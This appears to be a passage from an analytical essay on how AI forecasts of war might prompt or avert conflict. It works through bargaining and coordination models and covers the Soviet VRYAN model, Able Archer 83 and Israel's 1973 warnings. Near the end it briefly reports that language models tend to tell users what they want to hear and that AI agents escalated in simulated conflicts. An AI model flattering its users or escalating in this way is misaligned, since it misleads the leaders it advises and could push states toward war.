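Publication also makes surprise harder. If both sides disperse their aircraft, A might lose 50 by striking first and 80 if struck. That raises its threshold to 62.5%, so even an estimate of 51% is no reason to attack. But dispersal might take two days, and a leader who is thinking of striking has a reason to do it before then, so the most dangerous time is probably just after publication.

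Allies, mediators and voters can respond only to a forecast they know about. An ally might station troops in A as a guarantee, or threaten to withdraw its support if A attacks first. Voters can make a promise more believable. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), a standard work on why states fight, lists political damage at home among the things that make a government's announcements credible. A leader who promises on television not to strike first will lose support at home if she breaks her word. But voters may also punish her for looking weak, which discourages restraint.

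Fearon doubts that two states would fight merely because each expected the other to attack. If neither wants to attack unless the other does, he thinks they should be able to settle the matter by talking. Israel and Iran tried to do so in December 2025 by exchanging messages. But a government preparing a surprise attack would send the same reassurances, and in Fearon's own model, announcements that involve no risk or sacrifice change nothing when the speaker would gain by lying. A third party's forecast may be more believable if neither state controls the forecaster.

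Whoever decides when to publish can also use a public message to manipulate both sides. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, study two leaders who each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. For either leader, the gain from choosing the hawkish one is

μ − c + (d − μ) × p,

where p is the chance that the other side is hawkish, c is the cost of acting hawkishly, μ is the benefit of being the only aggressor, and d is the loss from being caught unprepared.

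If μ is 20, c is 50 and d is 90, a leader turns hawkish once p, the probability that the other side is hawkish, exceeds 43%, so an alarming message can push both sides towards conflict. If μ is 90 and d is 20, she is hawkish only while p is below 57%, and the same message can make her back down. The first leader behaves like the trackers in the traffic and bank examples, and the second like the hermits.

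In this model, the message contains nothing about A that A's leader doesn't already know. She reacts because B has heard it too, so a private message would be useless. Where each side fears the other, a hostile sender does harm even by staying silent. Such a sender speaks only when A's leader is a waverer, who would keep the peace unless frightened into hawkishness. Silence therefore suggests to B that A's leader is not a waverer. An AI company or ministry that published war forecasts only when it suited its purposes would have similar power, though publishing on a fixed schedule would remove much of it.

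Baliga and Sjöström's examples are provocations, not forecasts. In one, militants attacked India's parliament in December 2001. Baliga and Sjöström write that Pakistan's intelligence agency sponsored the attack. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border.

### Why people give a public number extra weight

People may rely on a public forecast more than its accuracy deserves, because it also helps them predict what others will do. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model a large population in which each person wants to act in line with the facts and also to stay close to what everyone else does. Let r, between 0 and 1, be the weight on matching others. Each person has a private estimate x with precision β and sees a public estimate y with precision α, where precision means 1 divided by the variance of the error.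 Each then chooses the action

(αy + β(1 − r)x) / (α + β(1 − r)).

In a hypothetical alliance, commanders are deciding how much danger to prepare for. Their own intelligence suggests a 20% chance of war, the public forecast is 45%, and the two are equally precise. If the commanders cared only about the facts, they would prepare for 32.5%, halfway between the two. If they gave four-fifths of the weight to matching one another, they would prepare for about 41%, much closer to the public forecast, even though none of them had misread the evidence.

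Commanders who want to match one another also take on more of the forecast's errors. If the forecast is 12 points too high, they prepare for 10 points too much danger, while commanders who care only about the facts prepare for 6 points too much.

Morris and Shin conclude that a more precise public signal always helps people who have no information of their own, but can harm people who do. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply that borrows their title, argues that the result favours transparency. The model gives this view some support, because extra precision does harm only if the public signal is less than one-eighth as precise as the private ones. A leading AI forecaster would probably exceed that threshold for most readers, though perhaps not for a government that knows its own war plans.

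Svensson's defence is weaker for a military crisis, because it is dangerous in itself for two armies to mobilise in unison. Welfare in the model depends only on how far actions are from the facts, so the model leaves out any benefit or harm from acting in unison.

*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that a change in a prediction-market price coordinates behaviour only if it lasts, people see and trust it, and no rival number competes with it. The evidence comes from the 2024 American presidential election. After the June debate, the market's probability of a Trump victory rose by 11 points, but four hours later it was only 2 points above where it had started. After the attempt on Trump's life in July, it rose by about the same amount and stayed there. Nechepurenko predicts that the lasting rise did more to coordinate donors, journalists and officials.

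That prediction remains untested, because nobody knows what those people would have done without the market. A four-hour spike may also matter more in war than in an election, because it is brief in a campaign that lasts months but long enough to launch an air force.

The point about rival numbers probably carries over better. If A's system gives 45% and B's gives 15%, neither leader can be sure which figure the other believes. The best-known forecast is also not necessarily the most accurate. Nechepurenko cites a comparison in which Polymarket, the most prominent platform, beat chance in 67% of its markets, while the much smaller PredictIt did so in 93%.

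### Cheap forecasts make secrecy weak

An AI forecast is harder to keep secret than earlier forecasts were, because even if the document is guarded, a rival can produce the same forecast by asking the same question.

In July 2026 the company FutureSearch let a writer ask its AI forecaster whether respiratory infections such as colds would halve in the United States by 2040. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources, charged $8 in credits and put the chance at 7%. A competing system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. The example shows that two separate systems can arrive at nearly the same number, though one question about colds is little evidence about forecasts of war.

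B's analysts may therefore be able to learn roughly what A's leader has heard without using a spy. They can ask a similar system for the chance of war within 90 days, and then ask what A would do if it believed the answer. A's advantage is then limited to what its secret data add to the forecast. If those data include orders intercepted from B, the advantage could still be decisive.

This makes it hard to tell A alone. It also makes separate briefings less dangerous, because each leader can guess that the other has a similar number. When A goes on alert, B's leader can at least consider that A may be responding to a forecast. But a guess is weaker than common knowledge, since A's leader may not know whether B asked, or how B worded the question. If the two governments use the same system, they will also share its mistakes, and each may take the other's alarm as confirmation of its own.

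Keeping a forecast quiet while mediators work also becomes less practical. Providers could refuse to answer questions about war, but a state with enough computing power can run its own system.

### A forecast of who would win

A leader might ask an AI who would win a war, as well as how likely one is. A shared forecast of who would win can prevent a war that a forecast of attack might cause.

Fearon asks why wars happen at all. War destroys things, so both sides should prefer a deal that gives each roughly what it would expect to get by fighting and spares what war would destroy. Suppose A and B are dividing the river valley, which is worth 1, and the winner of a war would take it all. A would win with probability 0.6, and war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers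 any share above 0.3, so any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting.

If the two sides disagree about their chances, the range of deals both would accept can disappear. If A believes it would win with probability 0.8, it expects 0.7 from war and won't accept less. If B thinks A's chance is only 0.5, B expects 0.4 from war and won't let A have more than 0.6. No division satisfies both. In general, a deal exists only if the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the combined cost of war. Here the gap is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2.

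A trusted forecast of 0.6 would restore the original range. A deal becomes possible even if each side moves just over a third of the way from its own estimate towards 0.6, because the gap between their estimates then falls below 0.2.

This works best when the two sides disagree because they have reasoned differently from the same facts, which Fearon suspects is common. If leaders disagreed mainly because of secrets, a rival's refusal to back down should make them think it stronger than they had supposed, and he knows of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis. When the disagreement does come from different reasoning, an AI that weighed the evidence better than either general staff could help a good deal.

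A forecast that both sides can see would help less when one side knows something the forecaster doesn't. Before their war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but it couldn't prove its strength to the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. An AI trained on public sources might well have predicted a Russian victory too. Russia would then have felt justified in refusing concessions, and Japan would have had no reason to believe the forecast.

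A forecast of victory can also show how much it matters who strikes first. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, and war would do each side damage worth 0.10 of what is in dispute. A will then refrain from attacking only if it gets a share of at least 0.65, and B only if A's share is at most 0.55. No deal can hold, even though both sides agree on every number. Fearon thinks advantages this large are rare, since rivals usually live in peace for years with the same weapons. He argues that, more often, a smaller advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and makes other disputes harder to settle.

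### A forecast of decline and the case for fighting now

A *preventive war* is one that a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. An accurate forecast, believed by both sides, can provide the motive.

Suppose the AI predicts that A's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.3 before the two states reach a final settlement over the valley. After the fall, B will give A no more than 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, because B would do better by fighting than by giving more. If B can dictate terms, A may get as little as 0.2. War today is worth 0.5 to A, so A does better by attacking now.

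B would like to prevent this. It expects only 0.3 from a war now, so it would promise A a permanent share of 0.55 and keep 0.45. But once B is stronger, it will have no reason to honour the promise, and A knows this. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. In his account, the declining state fears the peace it will later have to accept, and need not fear a later attack. Publishing the forecast does not solve the problem, since A and B already agree about the future. Telling only A would be worse, because B would not know that it needed to offer anything.

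But B can limit its own growth. If it holds back enough forces to keep A's future chance at 0.4 or more, A can still hope for 0.5 and has less reason to fight. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack.

Information about the cost of war can also remove the motive to attack. If a forecast convinces both governments that war would cost each of them 0.2 instead of 0.1, attacking now is worth only 0.4 to A, while a later settlement could give A as much as 0.5. A forecaster who publishes the coming shift in power without the likely cost of fighting may therefore omit the information that would have prevented war.

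Germany's fear of Russia before 1914 is the best-known example. German leaders saw Russian military power growing quickly. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans, where its Slavic allies threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's main partner. Fearon argues that Russia could not have convincingly promised restraint, because Austria-Hungary would have had to give way once Russia was stronger.

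Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered. A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fritz Fischer's school argues that Germany wanted the war. Jack Levy doubts that fear of decline alone is often sufficient to cause a war. Fearon, citing Levy, notes that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, which is hard to reconcile with a plan for preventive war. He concludes that the fear made Berlin more willing to take risks, and that misjudgements of Russian and British intentions also contributed substantially to the war.

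Those misjudgements show where a neutral forecast might have helped. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. German leaders gave this little weight because Russia had good reason to bluff. Three days earlier Germany's foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders might have given more weight to a trusted outsider's estimate that Russia would fight. But the same outsider would presumably have confirmed that Russia was growing stronger.

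### Forecasts of AI power as a motive

In 2026 some researchers applied the same reasoning to AI itself. They asked what a government would do if it expected a rival to gain overwhelming power from AI much more capable than people.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the possibility that other states will expect AI to make the United States vastly more powerful, and expect the country to use that power to threaten their survival. They think it far from clear that AI could give any state this much power, but the expectation alone might prompt an attack. American promises of restraint would be hard to believe, because penalties that matter today might seem trivial to a country that had become so powerful, and because later leaders might not share the aims of those who made the promises.

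Uncertainty makes rivals easier to reassure. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would then use it against them. If, for illustration, the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, it would put the danger at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. A trusted forecast that the United States was certain to get the advantage would raise that estimate to 50%, even though American intentions had not changed. Better forecasting could therefore mean that the United States has to do more to convince rivals of its restraint.

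AI power could also revive disagreement about who would win a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities like missiles, so two states might both expect victory. They also fear that AI might one day weaken a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding hidden submarines or stopping incoming missiles. Fearon, whom they cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat even systems designed by a superintelligent AI. Rendall and colleagues answer that unjustified fears could still make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

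In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney thinks that a country which developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage. A commenter on the post puts the chance below 10% and expects governments to be sceptical too. Delaney believes that more openness about AI capabilities would probably reduce the risk of war, but acknowledges that it could increase the risk if a state learned that its rival was further ahead than it had thought.

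The forecasts behind these fears are much less reliable than those in forecasting tournaments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, reviews predictions of when AI will match people at most valuable work. Every method has moved towards earlier dates. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put the central estimate in the 2030s, while some heads of AI companies expect it within one to four years. People with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions. The field has no resolved forecasts to check its accuracy against, so a government that went to war over such a forecast would be relying on an untested method.

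### What states will hide from the forecaster

All of these effects depend on the AI having good information, which states have reason to deny it. They may hide their strength to protect a surprise attack, or exaggerate it to win concessions. Delaney repeats a story that the Soviet Union flew the same aircraft over a military parade more than once to make its air force look larger. A state that knew which images and reports a forecasting system used could try similar tricks on the system.

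A state can also make itself unpredictable. If B's leader decides by lottery, with a 20% chance of attack, the best possible forecast is 20% until she draws the lot. That forecast is correct, but A can't tell from it which day to worry about. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori showed in a 2008 model that states may choose to arm unpredictably even when they start with no secrets from each other. So if forecasting improves, states may try harder to defeat it.

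Even without deliberate tricks, much may depend on things no outsider can know. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin landed heads. If so, even an excellent forecaster will seldom have good reason to announce a probability close to 0% or 100%.

Concealment has limits, though. Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke found in 2021 that states with reconnaissance satellites were less likely to take part in disputes with heavy casualties. Such states differ from others in many ways, but the finding suggests that their rivals did not hide everything the satellites could have seen. Mobilising at random also has drawbacks, because a state must pay for alerts it doesn't need and may frighten its neighbour into attacking.

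A leader can hide her intentions until the last hour, but a country can't easily hide ten years of economic growth, new railways or a larger army. Secrecy therefore conceals plans for a surprise attack better than a long-term shift in power, and forecasts that can motivate a preventive war are among those it hinders least. AI capabilities fall somewhere in between. Delaney observes that satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run inside it.

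## VRYAN: a Soviet computer model built to warn of nuclear attack

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and intelligence service, began using a computer model to warn of an American nuclear attack. Its results are a real example of a forecast that only one of the two governments saw. By one account, a low enough score from the model would have led the Soviet Union to attack first.

Most public knowledge of the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The US government released the report in 2015 with many passages blacked out.

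The board used the name VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", for both the model and a worldwide search for signs that an attack was coming. Here, VRYAN means only the model, and the search is called Operation RYAN, as historians usually call it, because the two are easier to judge separately.

### How the model measured Soviet strength

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. So the model compared the total power of the two countries, including their economies and politics as well as their weapons, rather than estimating the chance of war directly. Soviet writers called this balance the "correlation of forces".

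Military and economic specialists reportedly built the model using 40,000 weighted items, based on the factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, is said to have received monthly reports based on the model.

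The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it. The board reported these values:

| Soviet rating | Reported meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |
| Below 40 | The KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

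The rating compared Soviet power with American power, so a rating of 45 did not mean a 45% chance of war. If American power grew by a third while Soviet power stayed the same, a rating of 60 would drop to 45. This drop counted as a warning only because the model's designers assumed that a stronger America would be tempted to attack, and data on budgets or currency reserves could not test that assumption. A government that attacked because of the rating would be starting a preventive war in the belief that it was pre-empting an attack.

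The board suspected that Soviet leaders took the model seriously, because almost all of them had trained as engineers. Soviet military doctrine held that whichever side struck first with massed nuclear weapons would have an overwhelming advantage. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, its forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. Leaders who believed such figures would have had a low threshold for striking first.

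### The reported plan to attack below 40

The most alarming claim about VRYAN is that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40. The claim comes directly after a blacked-out passage in the board's report, so the public can't tell who made it or what it was based on. The report's summary makes a weaker claim, that the model would warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive attack "might be justified".

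The board also found that the model was apparently not tied to any military operational plan, and it had no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the results. The next sentence begins with "Nevertheless", followed by another deletion. The deleted text may strengthen the claim that an attack would follow, but the published text shows only that somebody made that claim, not that anyone had ordered an attack.

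An automatic rule of this kind would have been very dangerous, because ratings of 41 and 39 would have led to opposite decisions. Specialists had 40,000 weights to set, and they could have produced that difference by changing their minds about how much coal or computing mattered. The Americans did not know the threshold, so they could not have acted to avoid it.

### How Moscow's questions produced alarming answers

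Operation RYAN began in 1981. That March, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told officers that their objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", including preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, released the text of the speech and notes that there was no evidence that NATO intended such a strike.

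Andropov gave a special KGB institute until November to tell stations abroad what to look for. Some officers thought the rushed deadline produced poor questions. In February 1983 Moscow sent its stations in NATO countries a standing order to report every two weeks, even if they had learned nothing new. The tasks included watching nuclear weapons depots, which made sense, but also checking blood bank stocks and reporting movements of expensive jewellery and rare paintings.

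In London, none of the political officers who worked on these questions believed that an American surprise attack was near. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought their own station might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy the demand. But the officers kept sending whatever they could find.

In March 1984 the London station sent Moscow a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base. The information came from a British newspaper, but KGB stations did not normally name their sources in such cables, so a reader in Moscow could easily mistake it for secret intelligence. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors because blood drives were on Moscow's list, and headquarters praised that report as especially interesting.

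Schaefer, Jones and Fischer recount in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of East German documents with commentary, that Moscow required its intelligence officers to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The reports then alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called this a "vicious circle".

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each station sends an alarming report 90% of the time when an attack is coming, but also 80% of the time when none is, because Moscow insists on receiving something. Moscow wrongly believes the second figure is 10%. It starts with a 2% estimate of the chance of attack, then receives alarming reports from three stations. If it treats the reports as independent, its estimate rises to 94%. With the true figures, the estimate should rise only to 2.8%.

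In the same example, Moscow would learn more from a fortnight without an alarming report than from an alarm, because a quiet fortnight is twice as likely if no attack is coming (20%) as if one is (10%). The London station did often miss its fortnightly deadline, and Moscow responded with reminders.

The best-documented examples come from one station, and many depend on Gordievsky, so the circle may have been weaker elsewhere than they suggest. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, dismissed the programme as "window dressing". He said it consisted of regular reports that a given country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. If so, many stations were reassuring Moscow.

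It is also unclear whether the reports affected the model's rating. The board says that trivial items entered the database, but nothing in the published text shows that a blood drive changed the rating. The KGB kept a separate catalogue of 292 warning signs, and East German intelligence reported in 1986 that it could cover 226 of them. The surviving East German papers do not show how many signs would have to appear before anyone concluded that an attack was coming.

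### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It was the last part of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of manoeuvres. In the exercise's fictional plot, as described in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO responded with chemical weapons of its own and then with nuclear strikes.

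The advisory board thought two new features of the 1983 exercise probably added to Soviet fears. Staff tested new procedures for sending nuclear release orders, and messages moved imaginary forces from normal readiness to general alert. In earlier years, the imaginary forces had started on general alert.

Moscow's February order had already told KGB officers that an attack might come under the guise of manoeuvres. Soviet planners had reason to think so, since they had used exercises as cover before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. On 8 or 9 November, according to Gordievsky, Moscow sent its stations in Western Europe urgent telegrams reporting an alert at American bases. The telegrams implied that one possible explanation was the start of a countdown to a nuclear first strike. There was no alert, but the officers now had to look for evidence of one.

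Soviet forces took precautions. The advisory board reported that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November, commanders suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Some units were on 30-minute readiness around the clock. The Soviet Union also flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. The alert apparently ended on 11 November.

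These measures would have helped Soviet forces either to strike first or to retaliate if NATO struck. American intelligence agencies saw no large-scale preparations for war, but the board wondered whether the agencies would have detected them, and noted that Soviet commanders had tried to hide many of their precautions. The commanders may have been preparing a surprise attack, or they may have wanted to be able to retaliate without provoking the attack they feared.

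Leonard Perroots, a senior intelligence officer with the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against putting American forces on alert in response. The board said the officers in charge had "acted correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance", since nobody had told them how frightened Soviet leaders might be. If they had raised their forces' readiness, KGB officers could have confirmed the American alert that the telegrams had wrongly reported.

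### How close was war?

The board concluded that Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike and that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It had little doubt that the Able Archer exercise worried the Soviets, but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge".

American intelligence agencies had instead concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and treated Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. The board accepted that this had been a reasonable first guess, but thought analysts should also have considered the consequences of being wrong. Taking the Soviet fear seriously would have done little harm if it was only propaganda, but ignoring it could have been disastrous if it was real.

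Miles argues that war was not close. In his account, Operation RYAN was still little more than a research project in November 1983 and could not have warned of an attack. The documents Gordievsky smuggled out prove that the operation existed, but only his testimony, which the best-known early accounts all repeat, links it to the Able Archer exercise. Gordievsky himself has described the exercise as "not a cause of urgent concern".

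Andropov's private remarks also support Miles. In July 1981 he told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to get their way without fighting, though he added, "Maybe I am wrong." Miles also notes that historians who use archives from the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, tend to find less alarm than those who rely on Western sources.

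The East German records confirm that the warning system was unfinished. According to a report dated 7 November 1983, the day Able Archer began, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence had said that work on the problem was continuing but there were no central decisions yet. East Germany did not begin its own systematic collection until 1985. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer who had written an influential account of the war scare, admitted in his commentary on these records that Gordievsky's stark version had "mesmerized" him and most others.

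But an unfinished system can still frighten people. The KGB's head of foreign intelligence confirmed in October 1983 that some officers abroad were already reporting every two weeks. Soviet commanders could also react to NATO's Able Archer exercise without Operation RYAN, because military intelligence watched NATO exercises every year. Eight days after Able Archer ended, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov wrote in the newspaper *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for aggression. He may have meant this partly as propaganda, but a confidential military journal repeated the point three months later.

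Two Soviet officers later recalled concern in 1983, but not an expectation of imminent attack. Viktor Yesin, a general who had served in the missile forces, said those forces went on combat alert but "didn't have to get close to the launch". They knew NATO was holding an exercise, he said, but couldn't completely rule out an attack. Andrian Danilevich, a senior military strategist, remembered frightening moments but no sense of an immediate threat within the General Staff. He thought the KGB might have exaggerated the tension because it understood little about military affairs.

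Russian memoirs rarely mention Able Archer, which Miles takes as a sign that it caused little alarm. The National Security Archive suggests another reason: Soviet officials knew the exercise as part of Autumn Forge. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev did not recognise the name Able Archer in a 1990 interview, but called Autumn Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises. Even so, the Archive, which takes the war scare seriously, finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. The evidence that Soviet leaders nearly decided to attack is weak, despite strong evidence of fear and unusual military precautions.

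### Did the model ever change a decision?

The decision to start Operation RYAN is the best candidate for one that the computer model influenced. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) reports that in early 1981 the KGB used its computer program to prepare an estimate of world trends, which concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. A few months later, Andropov and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, launched the operation to search for signs of attack.

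The order of events suggests a link between the estimate and the alert but doesn't prove one. Fischer's source for the estimate is a 1995 newspaper article, and he says the origins of the alert are unclear. Soviet leaders had other reasons to worry, including President Reagan's rhetoric and American naval and air operations close to Soviet territory. Andropov and Ustinov were more suspicious of American intentions than their colleagues. They may have been persuaded by the model, or they may only have found in it a scientific-looking argument for what they already believed.

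There is even less evidence that the model influenced the military alert in November 1983. The published records contain no rating from that week and no order that refers to one. The exercise alone gave Soviet commanders enough reason to raise readiness.

Events in 1984 suggest that Soviet policy did not simply follow the model's rating. The model rated Soviet power at 45, only five points above the critical threshold, yet in late November the Soviet leader Konstantin Chernenko agreed to resume arms talks with the United States. By early 1985, according to the board, the KGB no longer took the threat of a surprise attack seriously. The board thought the most important reason was probably that the attack Moscow had been expecting for more than two years had not come.

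Schaefer suggests that Operation RYAN, by increasing Soviet anxiety, may even have contributed to the move towards disarmament under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. If so, the warnings were partly self-negating, because they made war less likely. This is a conjecture, and Gorbachev also had pressing economic reasons to cut military spending.

### What generative AI could add

*Computer Says, "War"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) distinguishes AI that could start a defensive response automatically from AI that could advise the people who decide whether to use force. VRYAN was an early advisory system. It produced a number, but a modern system can also write an explanation, simulate the enemy's next moves and show them on a map.

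Generative AI of this kind could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous in three ways. First, it could make unlikely disasters seem normal. If planners repeatedly see simulations in which a naval confrontation ends in nuclear war, they may begin to treat that outcome as the standard case and write it into their plans.

A system could also misclassify an ambiguous action and attach a convincing percentage to its mistake. In 2025 Iran retaliated for American strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar in a way designed to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised this as restraint, but a system with data only on the missiles might have classified it as aggression.

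The third danger is a feedback loop between two governments. One side's system predicts an attack, so that side raises its alert level. The other side's system classifies the alert as preparation for war and recommends a response, which the first system then counts as confirmation of its prediction. In Operation RYAN, the loop ran mostly inside Soviet intelligence, between headquarters and its stations. A loop between rival AI systems would involve the armed forces of both sides and could run much faster.

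Language models may also repeat the London station's mistake. They tend to agree with their users, so a leader who keeps asking for signs of attack may get them even if the signs mean nothing. The models' training data may add to the problem, because scholars have written far more about how crises escalate than about how leaders calm them.

The case for these dangers rests largely on argument and fictional crises, though some experimental evidence supports parts of it. Studies in aviation, medicine and military operations have found that people often follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In simulated conflicts, AI agents have repeatedly escalated when staying neutral would have been rational. But these results do not show that an AI-generated scenario has ever pushed two real governments towards war.

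Other evidence suggests that software can make people more cautious. In a 2024 war game about Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, players took longer to decide because they stopped to examine the reasoning behind the AI's advice. Such a delay could prevent a mistake, but it could be dangerous if an attack were under way. During a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analysts reportedly used software to understand what was happening at Pakistani bases, which made them less likely to mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

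The scholars Holmes and Wheeler argue that AI's unemotional analysis could help leaders understand a rival's point of view and find more opportunities for restraint. To do this with intelligence reports, a system would need information on where each report came from and why someone had sent it. The London station's cables to Moscow usually left out the source, and the station's officers had good reason to hide their motives.

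## Israel in May and October 1973: a warning, no attack, then a war

In April 1973 Israel's leaders heard that Egypt might attack within weeks. They prepared for war, and no attack came. In October Egypt and Syria attacked, and Israel began calling up its reserves only on the morning of the attack.

Israel had held Egypt's Sinai Peninsula and Syria's Golan Heights since the Six-Day War of 1967. It relied mainly on reservists, who needed time to reach the front. Israeli plans assumed more than 48 hours' warning, which the head of military intelligence had promised to give (Chorev, *Surprise Attack*, 1996).

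### The warnings before May

Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had threatened war before. He proclaimed 1971 the "year of decision" between war and peace, but the year ended and nothing had happened (Kipnis 2023). In November 1972, sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December.

Israel State Archives' *December 1972* summarises how Israel's leaders responded to that report. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought the chance that Egypt would try to cross the Suez Canal was "close to zero". David Elazar, the chief of staff, accepted this estimate but wanted to prepare anyway, because Sadat could do "illogical and stupid things". Prime Minister Golda Meir said of a war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." Some weeks later Israel learned that Sadat had dropped the plan for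 the moment.

The spring 1973 reports pointed to war in mid-May. On 24 April Zeira told Meir and other ministers about them, according to minutes described in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*. He still thought war unlikely. He believed Egypt knew it could not win and was making threats to make the world think it wanted to fight.

Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, took the danger more seriously. They began preparing the army for war under the code name Blue-White, and Zeira objected. The journalist Abraham Rabinovich recounts in *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) that the Egyptian army stood down shortly afterwards. Konstantinos Nizamis, a retired Greek air force officer, writes in *The Negative and the Print* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Blue-White cost Israel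 millions, embarrassed its leaders and made later warnings less credible.

One American forecast from the same month held up much better. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown*, Roger Merrick, a fairly junior analyst at the State Department, wrote that without a credible American peace initiative, the chance of war within six months was better than 50-50. This was a *conditional forecast*, a forecast of what will happen if someone does or does not take a stated action. Because Merrick gave a six-month period rather than a date in May, the quiet of May and June did little to discredit him.

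### What Israel's leaders concluded by October

Insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had kept calm. Rabinovich writes that neither Dayan nor Elazar readily challenged Zeira's analyses afterward. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, adds that Israeli commanders thought an attack more likely in May, when none came, than in October. Elazar complained that after being wrong in May he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Betts reports this second-hand, from a fellow scholar, but it fits Rabinovich's account.

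By September 25, Israel had received 11 warnings of war that month from foreign intelligence sources. That day, King Hussein of Jordan flew to a Mossad site near Tel Aviv and told Meir that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack. Egypt then announced a military exercise along the canal for the first week of October, and large convoys arrived there every night.

The quiet May was only one reason why Israel did not mobilise in response to these signs. Military intelligence also believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could counter Israel's air force and strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the conception". But Sadat was planning a limited war to force Israel to negotiate, which required neither ability. Anyone who held the theory would have expected a quiet May, and so could easily take the quiet as confirmation.

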